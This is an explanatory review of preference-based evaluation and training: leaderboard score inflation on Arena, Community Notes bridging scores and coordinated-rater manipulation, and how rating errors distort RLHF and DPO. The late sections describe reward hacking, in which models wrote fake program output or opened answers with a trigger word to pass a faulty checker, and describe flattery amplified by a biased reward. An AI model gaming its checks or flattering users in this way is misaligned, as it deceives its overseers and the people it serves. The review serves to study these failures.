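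This inflates a score even when all the entries are identical. Suppose the random error in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the top score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points above their true level, because the highest of 27 draws averages about two standard deviations above the mean.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice. It scored 1,069 under one label and 1,052 under the other, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the scores' confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, and a gap of 17 points is ordinary noise, but a company that can pick its best result benefits from such noise.

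The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 entries in one place and about 50 points from 20 entries in another. Arena objected that the spread between simulated models was arbitrary, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a figure closer to Arena's. With 3,000 votes per model, the random error has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points.

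A company can gain more if its entries really differ, because it then also finds the version that voters like most. Two different versions of a larger model submitted by Singh and colleagues scored 1,097 and 1,059. Fresh votes would remove the part of the gap due to luck but leave any real difference. Arena considers finding the preferred version a benefit, since a benchmark should help people find the best model.

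The version voters like most may not be the one the public receives. In a statement about Llama 4 quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the openly available version to the site.

Companies with many entries also collect more of Arena's data, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When they raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the Arena Hard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge picks the winners on that benchmark, so the result doesn't show that human voters would like the model more, but it does suggest that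 a model can learn to do well on prompts like Arena's without improving much elsewhere.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models. Arena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, and that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

### What Arena has changed

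Arena has since changed its methods in several ways:

- In July 2025 it began giving less weight to votes between models that appear often, so that frequently shown models don't dominate the calculation.
- In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It also began marking scores from anonymous tests as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive after the model's release.
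- In November 2025 it added a separate ranking for expert-level questions, which make up 5.5% of all prompts.
- In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula.

The preliminary label deals with lucky scores, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several unreleased models on voters, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on how many models a developer could test at once, such as three, and for every score to be published.

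Correcting for position is uncontroversial, because the side of the screen an answer appears on has nothing to do with its quality. Correcting for length, warmth and flattery is harder, because they are part of the answer. Someone has to decide how much users' liking for them should count, because that can't be determined from the votes.

Arena also started ranking AI agents in June 2026, partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. Behaviour needs careful interpretation too. One score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. A model that made no mistakes could earn no credit. Arena changed the score in September 2026 to cover every turn it could judge.

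### Finding the careful users

Gold items are hard to use with ordinary users, because people ask their own questions and have no reason to answer a test. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to check users without them. The developer shows each user pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A careful user will choose the stronger model more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each about equally. If careful users prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

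$$\frac12 + \eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

With $\mu$ = 0.74, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 in about 27. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts, in a loop similar to Dawid–Skene's, and drops the least attentive users.

Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who gave 50 labels each. Dropping the bottom fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 63% to 67% in one test and from 67% to 73% in another, despite leaving less data. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then choose the same way.

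A reward model made the simulated users' careful choices, so the study shows that the method can find random clicking when everyone else agrees about quality. Real users may prefer the weaker model for good reasons, such as its shorter answers, and the method would treat them as careless. The method also can't detect a bias that users share. If the stronger model flatters people, the method will treat users who like flattery as especially attentive.

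### Learning from what communities accept

Specialist communities may meet the first condition for good crowd judgement better than the general public. Historians on a forum know more history than a typical chatbot user, and they show what they value through the answers they approve, discuss or ignore. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) uses this behaviour in place of preference labels.

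Their method converts each response into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. For a new question, it finds the 150 most similar past questions and measures how closely a candidate answer $x$ resembles the responses $x_j$ that the community gave to them:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\left(\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150} e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ controls how quickly a past response's influence falls with distance. An answer scores highly if it is close to many past responses.

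In seven Reddit communities, the method gave the higher score to the answer members preferred in 57% to 72% of pairs. A reward model trained on human preferences did so in 65% to 80% of pairs, and guessing would be right in 50%. The method nearly matched the reward model on a history forum (72% against 74%) but did much worse on a cooking forum (57% against 72%). It did better where members' votes were more one-sided.

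Gerard and Volkova then used the scores to train a small language model for eating disorder support groups and for Russian-language groups that document conflict. In 54% to 58% of comparisons, AI judges preferred its answers to those of a model trained only to imitate the same posts. Experts in each field checked the AI judges on 200 examples, and the experts' rankings correlated strongly with the judges'. The gain is modest, but it required no preference labels, which helps because asking vulnerable people to rate answers about eating disorders could do harm.

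The score measures how typical an answer is of what a community accepts, which may differ from what is true or safe. If forum members often said they took ibuprofen with warfarin and were fine, the same claim from a chatbot would score well. Accepted posts also reflect the choices of moderators and active members more than those of people who only read or have left, and a coordinated group could distort what gets accepted. Gerard and Volkova advise against using the method across a whole platform, or in communities that are small, polarised or harmful.

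### Citations as feedback on research ideas

Citations are a slower kind of feedback that scientists give one another. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. They trained language models to predict the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the more cited paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%.

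Training raised the accuracy of their best model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which are newer than those in the training data. It also improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two conference papers got higher review scores. Author fame doesn't explain all of the gain, because the models also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same academic.

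These results show that a model can learn which work other researchers are likely to notice and use. Citations don't establish that a paper is correct, and they aren't independent, since researchers often find papers through other papers' citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first.

The team then used a smaller version of this judge as a reward model to train another model to propose research ideas. A majority of three AI judges preferred its ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the rewards came from a judge with no citation training, so citations account for only part of the improvement. Nobody has carried out the proposed research, which would test the ideas much better than AI judges' preferences do.

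## Scoring by agreement across opposed groups

Upvotes and citations favour whatever is most popular, so a large group can decide the result without anyone else's support. A bridging score instead rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X, is the best-known bridging system. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta now uses X's algorithm on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

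A contributor who finds a post misleading can write a short note, usually with sources. Other contributors rate the note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X shows the note to everyone only if its bridging score is high enough.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The algorithm predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

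- $\mu$ is a baseline shared by all ratings.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency.
- $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. This is its bridging score.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Raters never state their politics. The algorithm estimates every term from the ratings alone, by looking for the values that best predict them. It gives similar viewpoints to raters who often agree with one another. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice the scale closely follows left–right politics. X repeats the whole calculation every hour, for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

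*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation for a single note as fitting a line to points on a chart. Each point is a rater, with their viewpoint on the horizontal axis and their rating, minus the baseline and their leniency, on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's viewpoint, and the line's height where the rater's viewpoint is zero is the bridging score. Approval from one side mostly makes the line steeper, while approval from both sides raises the line.

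A note can appear publicly if it scores at least 0.40. X also requires the note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives −0.08 as the highest score that counts as "not helpful". Notes that score between the two cutoffs stay at "needs more ratings".

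### An 80–20 community

Suppose a community splits 80 to 20. Everyone in the larger group likes note A and nobody in the smaller group does, while 70% of each group likes note B. Assume the larger group has a viewpoint of +1, the smaller group has a viewpoint of −1, and all raters are equally lenient, with $i_u$ = 0. The baseline is 0.17, the value that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports for X's full dataset.

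Without regularisation, the predictions can match each group's average rating exactly. For note A, that means

$$0.17 + i_A + f_A = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.17 + i_A - f_A = 0$$

Adding the equations gives $i_A$ = 0.33, and subtracting them gives $f_A$ = 0.5. For note B, both groups average 0.7, so $f_B$ = 0 and $i_B$ = 0.7 − 0.17 = 0.53.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger group | 100% | 70% |
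| Approval in the smaller group | 0% | 70% |
| Raw average | 80% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bridging score | 0.33 | 0.53 |

A has the best raw average, but B has the best bridging score and is the only one to reach 0.40. The group sizes don't appear in the equations, so the scores would be the same if the community split 99 to 1. Weighting raters by how often they agree with the consensus would instead reduce the smaller group's influence.

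### What regularisation changes

Regularisation adds a penalty for large values, which limits how much a few ratings can affect the estimates. The penalty is 0.15 on the baseline, leniency and note scores, and 0.03 on viewpoints.

The example assumed that zero lies midway between the groups, but the formula alone doesn't require this. If zero were at the average rater's viewpoint, 0.6 on this scale, A would score 0.63 and win. The heavier penalty on scores also prevents most of that shift, because explaining one-sided approval through viewpoints incurs a smaller penalty. If notes that please only the smaller group are as common as notes like A, zero moves about a fifth of the way from the midpoint towards the larger group, by a rough calculation. This raises A's score by about 0.1, which still leaves it below B's. The larger group therefore keeps a small advantage, although A would still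 fail the limit on a note's viewpoint.

The penalty has a bigger effect on notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

$$i_n = \bar r \cdot \frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

Here $k$ is the number of ratings, and $\bar r$ is the average rating after subtracting the baseline, leniency and viewpoint terms. Note B would score 0.28 with ten ratings and 0.49 with 100, and would need 28 ratings to reach 0.40. Even a note that everyone calls helpful would need nine.

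This keeps a few lucky ratings from getting a note published on X, but it holds back good notes on posts that few contributors see. It can also make an approving rating count against a note, if the rater is very lenient or shares the note's viewpoint.

### Accuracy, coverage and delay

The best evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study in which medical professionals checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines. They found 98% of the notes accurate according to Laprevotte, or 97% according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Vaccine claims are easier to check than many political ones because good medical sources exist, so the rate may be lower for other topics.

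X publishes only a small share of the notes that people and AI systems propose. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the R Street Institute think tank's study of 423,915 notes, separates those written by people from those written by AI.

| Notes | Period | Share shown publicly |
|---|---|---|
| All notes on X (Selvam and colleagues) | January 2021 to January 2025 | 7.9% |
| Human notes on X (R Street Institute) | September 2025 to March 2026 | 8.9% |
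| AI notes on X (R Street Institute) | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% |
| All notes on X (Laprevotte) | November 2025 to August 2026 | 10.7% |
| Notes on Meta's platforms (Laprevotte) | Reported in March 2026 | 6% |

Most unpublished notes haven't been judged unhelpful. In the January 2025 data, 88.1% of notes needed more ratings and only 4.0% were "not helpful". Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met X's other main conditions but scored below 0.40. About a third would have passed if they had received enough further ratings like those they already had. But 44% of the older notes in that third received no more usable ratings after their first day.

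Notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. R Street Institute found a median of about six hours, but it measured from when someone wrote the note and excluded notes that never reached a verdict.

Laprevotte proposes a faster rule that publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. On past data, using this rule alongside X's would have published 39% more notes. X sometimes asks contributors to rate randomly chosen notes, and 85.8% of those ratings were positive for the added notes, compared with 90.8% for the notes X published. The rule would also make it easier for coordinated accounts to get a note published, so some of the current delay protects against manipulation.

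Coordinated raters can still partly get around that protection. Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. X now compares a note's score with one based only on ratings it requested, and blocks the note if the two differ too much. Coordinated raters can also keep good notes hidden. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a group making up 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted.

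### When agreement and truth come apart

The main objection to bridging is that approval from both sides doesn't make a statement true. If neither side knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, a note calling the combination safe could score well. A correct note can also fail because it is divisive. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other find it helpful, its score in the simple example is 0.55 − 0.17 = 0.38, and it stays hidden however many people rate it. The R Street Institute describes notes with dozens of mostly positive ratings that X held back because the support came from one side.

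Supporters can reply that the score was never meant to measure truth. A correction helps only if the people who believed the post listen to it, and they may not listen to a note that only one side accepts. The rule also holds back false notes. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, looked at 60 notes on a false claim that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Eight of the notes argued that the claim was true. X's AI tool also got it wrong at first, because it checked whether a screenshot was real, not whether the claim was true. None of the erroneous notes reached consensus.

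This reply is convincing for a system that can show nothing. X can leave a post without a note until both sides agree, although a false post then goes uncorrected. A chatbot has to say something to the user who asks about warfarin, and the answer most acceptable to both sides may be vague or wrong. A developer who trains a chatbot on a bridging score should therefore check facts separately and use the score only to choose among answers that pass.

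### Training a model on the predicted score

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using the bridging score to train models that write notes. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF):

1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how raters with different viewpoints would rate a new note.
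2. Calculate the bridging score that the note would earn from those predicted ratings.
3. Use that score as the reward, so that the writing model learns to produce notes with high predicted scores.

Suppose the reward model predicts that one draft would please 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one, while another would please 70% of each. In an 80–20 community, ordinary RLHF would tend to favour the first draft, which has 80% approval overall. RLCF would favour the second, which has a predicted score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the first. Tong and colleagues also call their training on citations RLCF, but their method doesn't require agreement between opposed groups.

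Li and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for helpfulness scores could learn to write persuasive notes that are false. Its notes could also converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest giving some reward for novelty, and having AI models debate a note's merits to help raters find errors. AI writers could also produce far more notes than volunteers can rate. Ratings may already be getting scarcer. The news site Indicator reports research showing that contributors, notes and ratings all declined in the three months after X's chatbot Grok launched.

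The closest implementation with published results comes from X's team. Miller and colleagues describe an AI writer that includes a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful. They don't say whether its reward was a predicted bridging score. Other models predict which posts need a note and reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three.

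In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published, while using 22% of the ratings. It needed about a quarter as many ratings per published note as other writers did, which suggests that AI writers don't have to overload raters. But the team didn't test how much the training contributed, and much of the reduction in ratings probably came from rejecting and deleting weak notes. The team also measured success by approval, so the results don't show whether the notes were more accurate.

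An independent test suggests that AI notes can earn good ratings from both left- and right-leaning raters even without this training. Li and Bakker used existing models to build an AI note writer that published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

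The AI notes were still shown publicly less often than human notes on the same posts, 13% against 18%. X let AI writers see posts only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher bridging scores, 0.21 against 0.18. Raters' most distinctive complaint about the AI notes was that they weren't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

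X also lets contributors suggest changes to AI-drafted notes. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes from the first three months. Revision raised the notes' scores, though suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints helped less. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes became public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The typical collaborative note had five raters, and 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each revision had to win much of its support again. De and colleagues suggest carrying forward some information from earlier ratings.

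### Bridging between schools of experts

A bridging score suits an expert field divided into long-standing camps that are all competent. Suppose some clinicians usually treat chronic back pain with surgery and others with exercise, and the evidence for a particular kind of patient is mixed. If surgeons outnumber the others four to one in the pool, a majority vote will favour answers that recommend surgery, while a bridging score will favour an answer that both camps consider a fair account of the options.

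If the developer knows which camp each clinician belongs to, it doesn't need to estimate their viewpoints. Averaging the two camps' approval rates with equal weight gives 50% for an answer like note A and 70% for one like note B. With five raters from each camp, the second figure would have a standard error of about 14 points, so separating close results would take more raters. The developer should also publish each camp's rate, because a 70% average could mean 70% approval in both camps or 100% in one and 40% in the other.

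Estimating viewpoints from ratings is harder in expert projects. Under X's penalties, even a unanimously approved answer would need nine ratings, which would cost $126 at $14 each. Raters would also have to judge many of the same items before opposed groups could be identified. HealthBench has too few ratings per case for this, and because its physicians' disagreements mostly depend on the case, there is little reason to expect stable groups.

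Some fields are divided over more than one issue. Clinicians might disagree about surgery and, separately, about how much choice to leave to the patient. X's algorithm uses a single viewpoint scale, so an answer could appeal to both sides of the first dispute but only one side of the second. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) models Community Notes with two scales, but Selvam and colleagues caution that extra scales may capture differences such as tone or humour instead of real divisions of opinion.

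The method is a poor choice when one group is simply wrong. If half the raters believed ibuprofen was safe to take with warfarin, a clear warning would divide them, and a vaguer answer might score higher.

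## How rating errors affect the trained model

Most datasets still contain some wrong labels after screening, weighting and adjudication. The harm depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors make the reward model's scores less precise, and more data can partly make up for them. Systematic errors teach the reward model to repeat the raters' mistakes, which later training can amplify.

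### From labels to scores

Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but a share $e$ of all labels flip at random. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and the label didn't flip, or if the rater preferred B and it did. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e$$

If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 20% of labels flip, 68% of labels favour A. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, A's lead shrinks from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. But A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, so a reward model with enough data can still put the answers in the right order. The developer would need about 3.8 times as many labels to be as sure that most raters prefer A as they would be without the flips.

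Now suppose no labels flip, but a fifth come from people who always choose the longer answer. The table shows the share of labels that favour the longer answer in each case.

| Pair | No errors | 20% of labels flip at random | 20% come from people who always choose length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer is better | 80% | 68% | 84% |
| Both are equally good | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| The shorter answer is better | 20% | 32% | 36% |

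Random flips pull the figure in every row towards 50%, while raters' habit of choosing the longer answer raises it. When two answers are equally good, the reward model learns to score the longer one 0.41 points higher, an error that more labels wouldn't remove.

A large enough bias can also reverse which of two answers ranks higher. If 40% of labels came from raters who always choose the longer answer, a short answer that 80% of the other raters prefer would get only 48% of the labels. If a random 40% of labels were reversed instead, it would still get 56%.

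### How training amplifies a bias

If λ is the strength of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's original probability $\pi_0(y)$ by a factor that depends on its score $r(y)$:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers open with flattery, and the reward model wrongly gives these answers one extra point. With λ = 0.25, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so 53% of the trained model's answers open with flattery. The problem would barely have shown up in a test on the starting model's answers. This is one plausible explanation for the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

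Random errors don't favour any particular kind of answer, but they shrink the gaps between scores, so the same drift penalty keeps the model closer to where it started. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. It concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or there is a drift penalty.

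*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much additional data helps. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for true human preferences and had it label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The true quality of the chosen answers rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If gains were exactly proportional to this term, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise them by only 40%.

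The trend persisted when the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, but the fit was looser, and they suspect that noisy data needs more comparisons. The noise was milder than 33.6% sounds because it mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality. A pair three points apart had only a 5% chance of being mislabeled.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

More data helps much less when its labels are poor. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million of them. Their pipeline has five steps:

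1. People check a small set of pairs. They can use search engines and AI tools, but must make the final decision themselves.
2. The team trains a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tests it against the human-checked ones.
3. Where the reward model is wrong or unsure, the pipeline finds up to eight similar unchecked pairs.
4. AI models label those pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.
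5. The rest of the work needs no people. The pipeline keeps pairs whose labels agree with the reward model and has AI models reconsider the others. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, helps to filter the data.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks with 8 billion parameters, while the best earlier open model averaged 73.8 with 70 billion. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting reward model, while adding curated data improved it steadily.

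The uncurated pairs provide little evidence about human raters, however. Liu and colleagues put the data that people had originally labelled into the first stage of the pipeline. These 12 million pairs belong to the second stage, so their labels probably came from AI models or other automatic methods.

A smaller experiment tested human labelling directly, using the first round of the pipeline. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

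| Data used to train the reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs labelled from the conversation and answers alone | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs labelled with notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs labelled with the notes, search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

The first gain may be chance, since scores from the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points even before this labelling. The last gain is large enough to suggest that the same people do much better work with good instructions and tools. In a related test, AI labelling without human examples added only 0.1 points.

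The experiment didn't vary the number of raters, so it doesn't show how many a project needs. Annotators also followed set guidelines instead of giving their own preferences, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority views.

### Experiments that add errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of errors by corrupting good data. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flipped preference labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons. Most other recent experiments corrupt an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for computer code:

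- Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed test results while training a model to write code.
- Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors in arithmetic.
- Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put wrong answers into the answer key for a set of maths problems. They also studied real human errors in a dataset of database queries.

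| Study | Model size | Errors | Result compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | 10% to 30% of preference labels flip | Win rate against the clean-label model falls from 45.9% to 34.5% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 8 billion | Test results reverse for 5% to 50% of problems | Within 1 point up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, much worse from 40% |
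| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7 and 7 billion | Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7 and 7 billion | Checker passes any answer with a certain word | Learning stalls or accuracy collapses |
| Zhu and Kang | 7 billion | 10% to 100% of maths answers are wrong | 1.5 to 9.8 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | 32 to 685 billion | Human errors in 62% of 600 database tasks | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |

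The trigger words show how a rare error can come to dominate training. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but kept doing mostly correct arithmetic. Soon nearly every answer passed, so the ratings no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote fake program output with arbitrary numbers. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

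Rubric-based training has similar weaknesses. Wang, Hao and colleagues, as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, planted eight biases in AI judges. Models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, but not the other two. Zhou, Li and colleagues found that incomplete rubrics lowered a model's score gradually, while reversed criteria cut it from 23.4 to 2.9.

### Why the findings differ

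Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and each error reversed the results for all of the model's answers to that problem. Because training compares those answers with one another, an error reverses the direction of learning for that problem. With an error rate of $e$, the average training signal is $1-2e$ times the correct one, the same factor as in the label formula. At a 20% error rate, 60% of the signal remains, and the errors tend to cancel out over time. A 10% error rate lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891 when each error reversed the results for all answers to a problem, and to 0.864 when errors affected individual answers.

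Errors in stored ratings do more harm because training reuses the same wrong labels. This may be one reason Luo and colleagues found more damage, although their win rates aren't directly comparable with accuracy points.

Zhu and Kang took the wrong maths answers from the model's own mistakes, which made them more harmful because training rewarded errors the model was already inclined to make. The model earned 149% more reward with this answer key than with the correct one. They also found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers in the original dataset, which an earlier study had used, were correct. Some reports that models tolerate wrong answers remarkably well were therefore based on training data with fewer errors than described.

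The effect of rating errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark when trained with errors on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without them. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at an error rate of 30%. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the evidence that models tolerate errors may not apply to other model families.

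Systematic errors are also less harmful when a model can't exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied a set of coding tests that passed some wrong programs. It found that these faults inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on separate tests.

Human raters could produce any of these patterns. Misclicks are close to random, while a preference for confident answers is systematic and easy for a model to exploit. The database experiment is the only one in the table with real human errors, and it found a substantial loss at every model size.

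### Training losses that allow for errors

A developer can change the training loss to account for wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

Here $L_{\text{recorded}}$ is the ordinary loss for the label in the dataset, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss for the opposite label. In the first warfarin example, the untrained reward model gave the physician's choice a probability of 38%, so these losses are 0.97 and 0.47. If $e$ is 0.2, the robust loss is 1.14 when the recorded label is correct and 0.31 when it has flipped. The average is 0.8 × 1.14 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.97, which equals the ordinary loss for the correct label.

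This works only if every label has the same chance of being flipped, regardless of what the answers contain, and the developer knows that chance. Estimates can vary widely even for one dataset. For HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's predictions differed from 25% of the labels, and reversing those labels improved the model trained on them.

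Luo and colleagues tested several methods on randomly flipped labels and gave robust DPO the true flip rate. A win rate of 50% means a model is as good as one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO, their own method | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

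Robust DPO recovered only part of the loss even though its assumption held. One likely reason is that dividing by $1-2e$ also magnifies chance variation, by a factor of 2.5 when the flip rate is 30%.

The newer methods treat labels as suspect when they conflict with the model's predictions. They did better, but they also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so some of their advantage doesn't come from fixing errors. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over good and bad labels. RW-DPO was more selective, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

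Systematic errors are harder to correct. In a simulation by the same team, labels were flipped depending on a feature unrelated to true preferences. The error in the direction of the learned preferences was 0.591 for ordinary DPO, 0.592 for robust DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.153 when the labels were correct. Zhu and Kang likewise found that a correction designed for random errors didn't help with wrong maths answers, even when they gave it the true error rates.

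*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the content of each pair of responses to estimate the probability that its label was flipped. This is more realistic than assuming the same probability for every pair, but if most raters share a bias, it is impossible to tell from their labels alone which ones are wrong.

### Why a biased reward model can pass its test

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of training. If the same pool supplied both the training and test labels, copying the pool's bias raises the model's test score.

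Suppose the accurate answer is the longer one in half of all pairs. Raters choose the accurate answer 90% of the time when it is longer, but only 40% when it is shorter. The table compares two reward models on these pairs.

| Reward model | Matches held-out ratings | Picks the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the longer answer | 75% | 50% |
| Always prefers the accurate answer | 65% | 100% |

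The test would lead the developer to choose the useless model over the perfect one.

A high score on a standard benchmark can hide similar faults. An earlier Skywork reward model scored 94.3% on RewardBench, a widely used test. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, it chose the better answer 71.9% of the time when both answers had the same style. When the worse answer had the better style, it did so only 42.1% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model trained on the 26 million curated pairs scored 86.5% on those harder cases, so better data can greatly reduce this weakness.

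Rating errors can make the trained model worse even when accuracy on held-out preferences rises. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flipped labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger. With one training method, accuracy rose slightly as more labels were flipped, but with half the labels flipped, the trained model won fewer comparisons.

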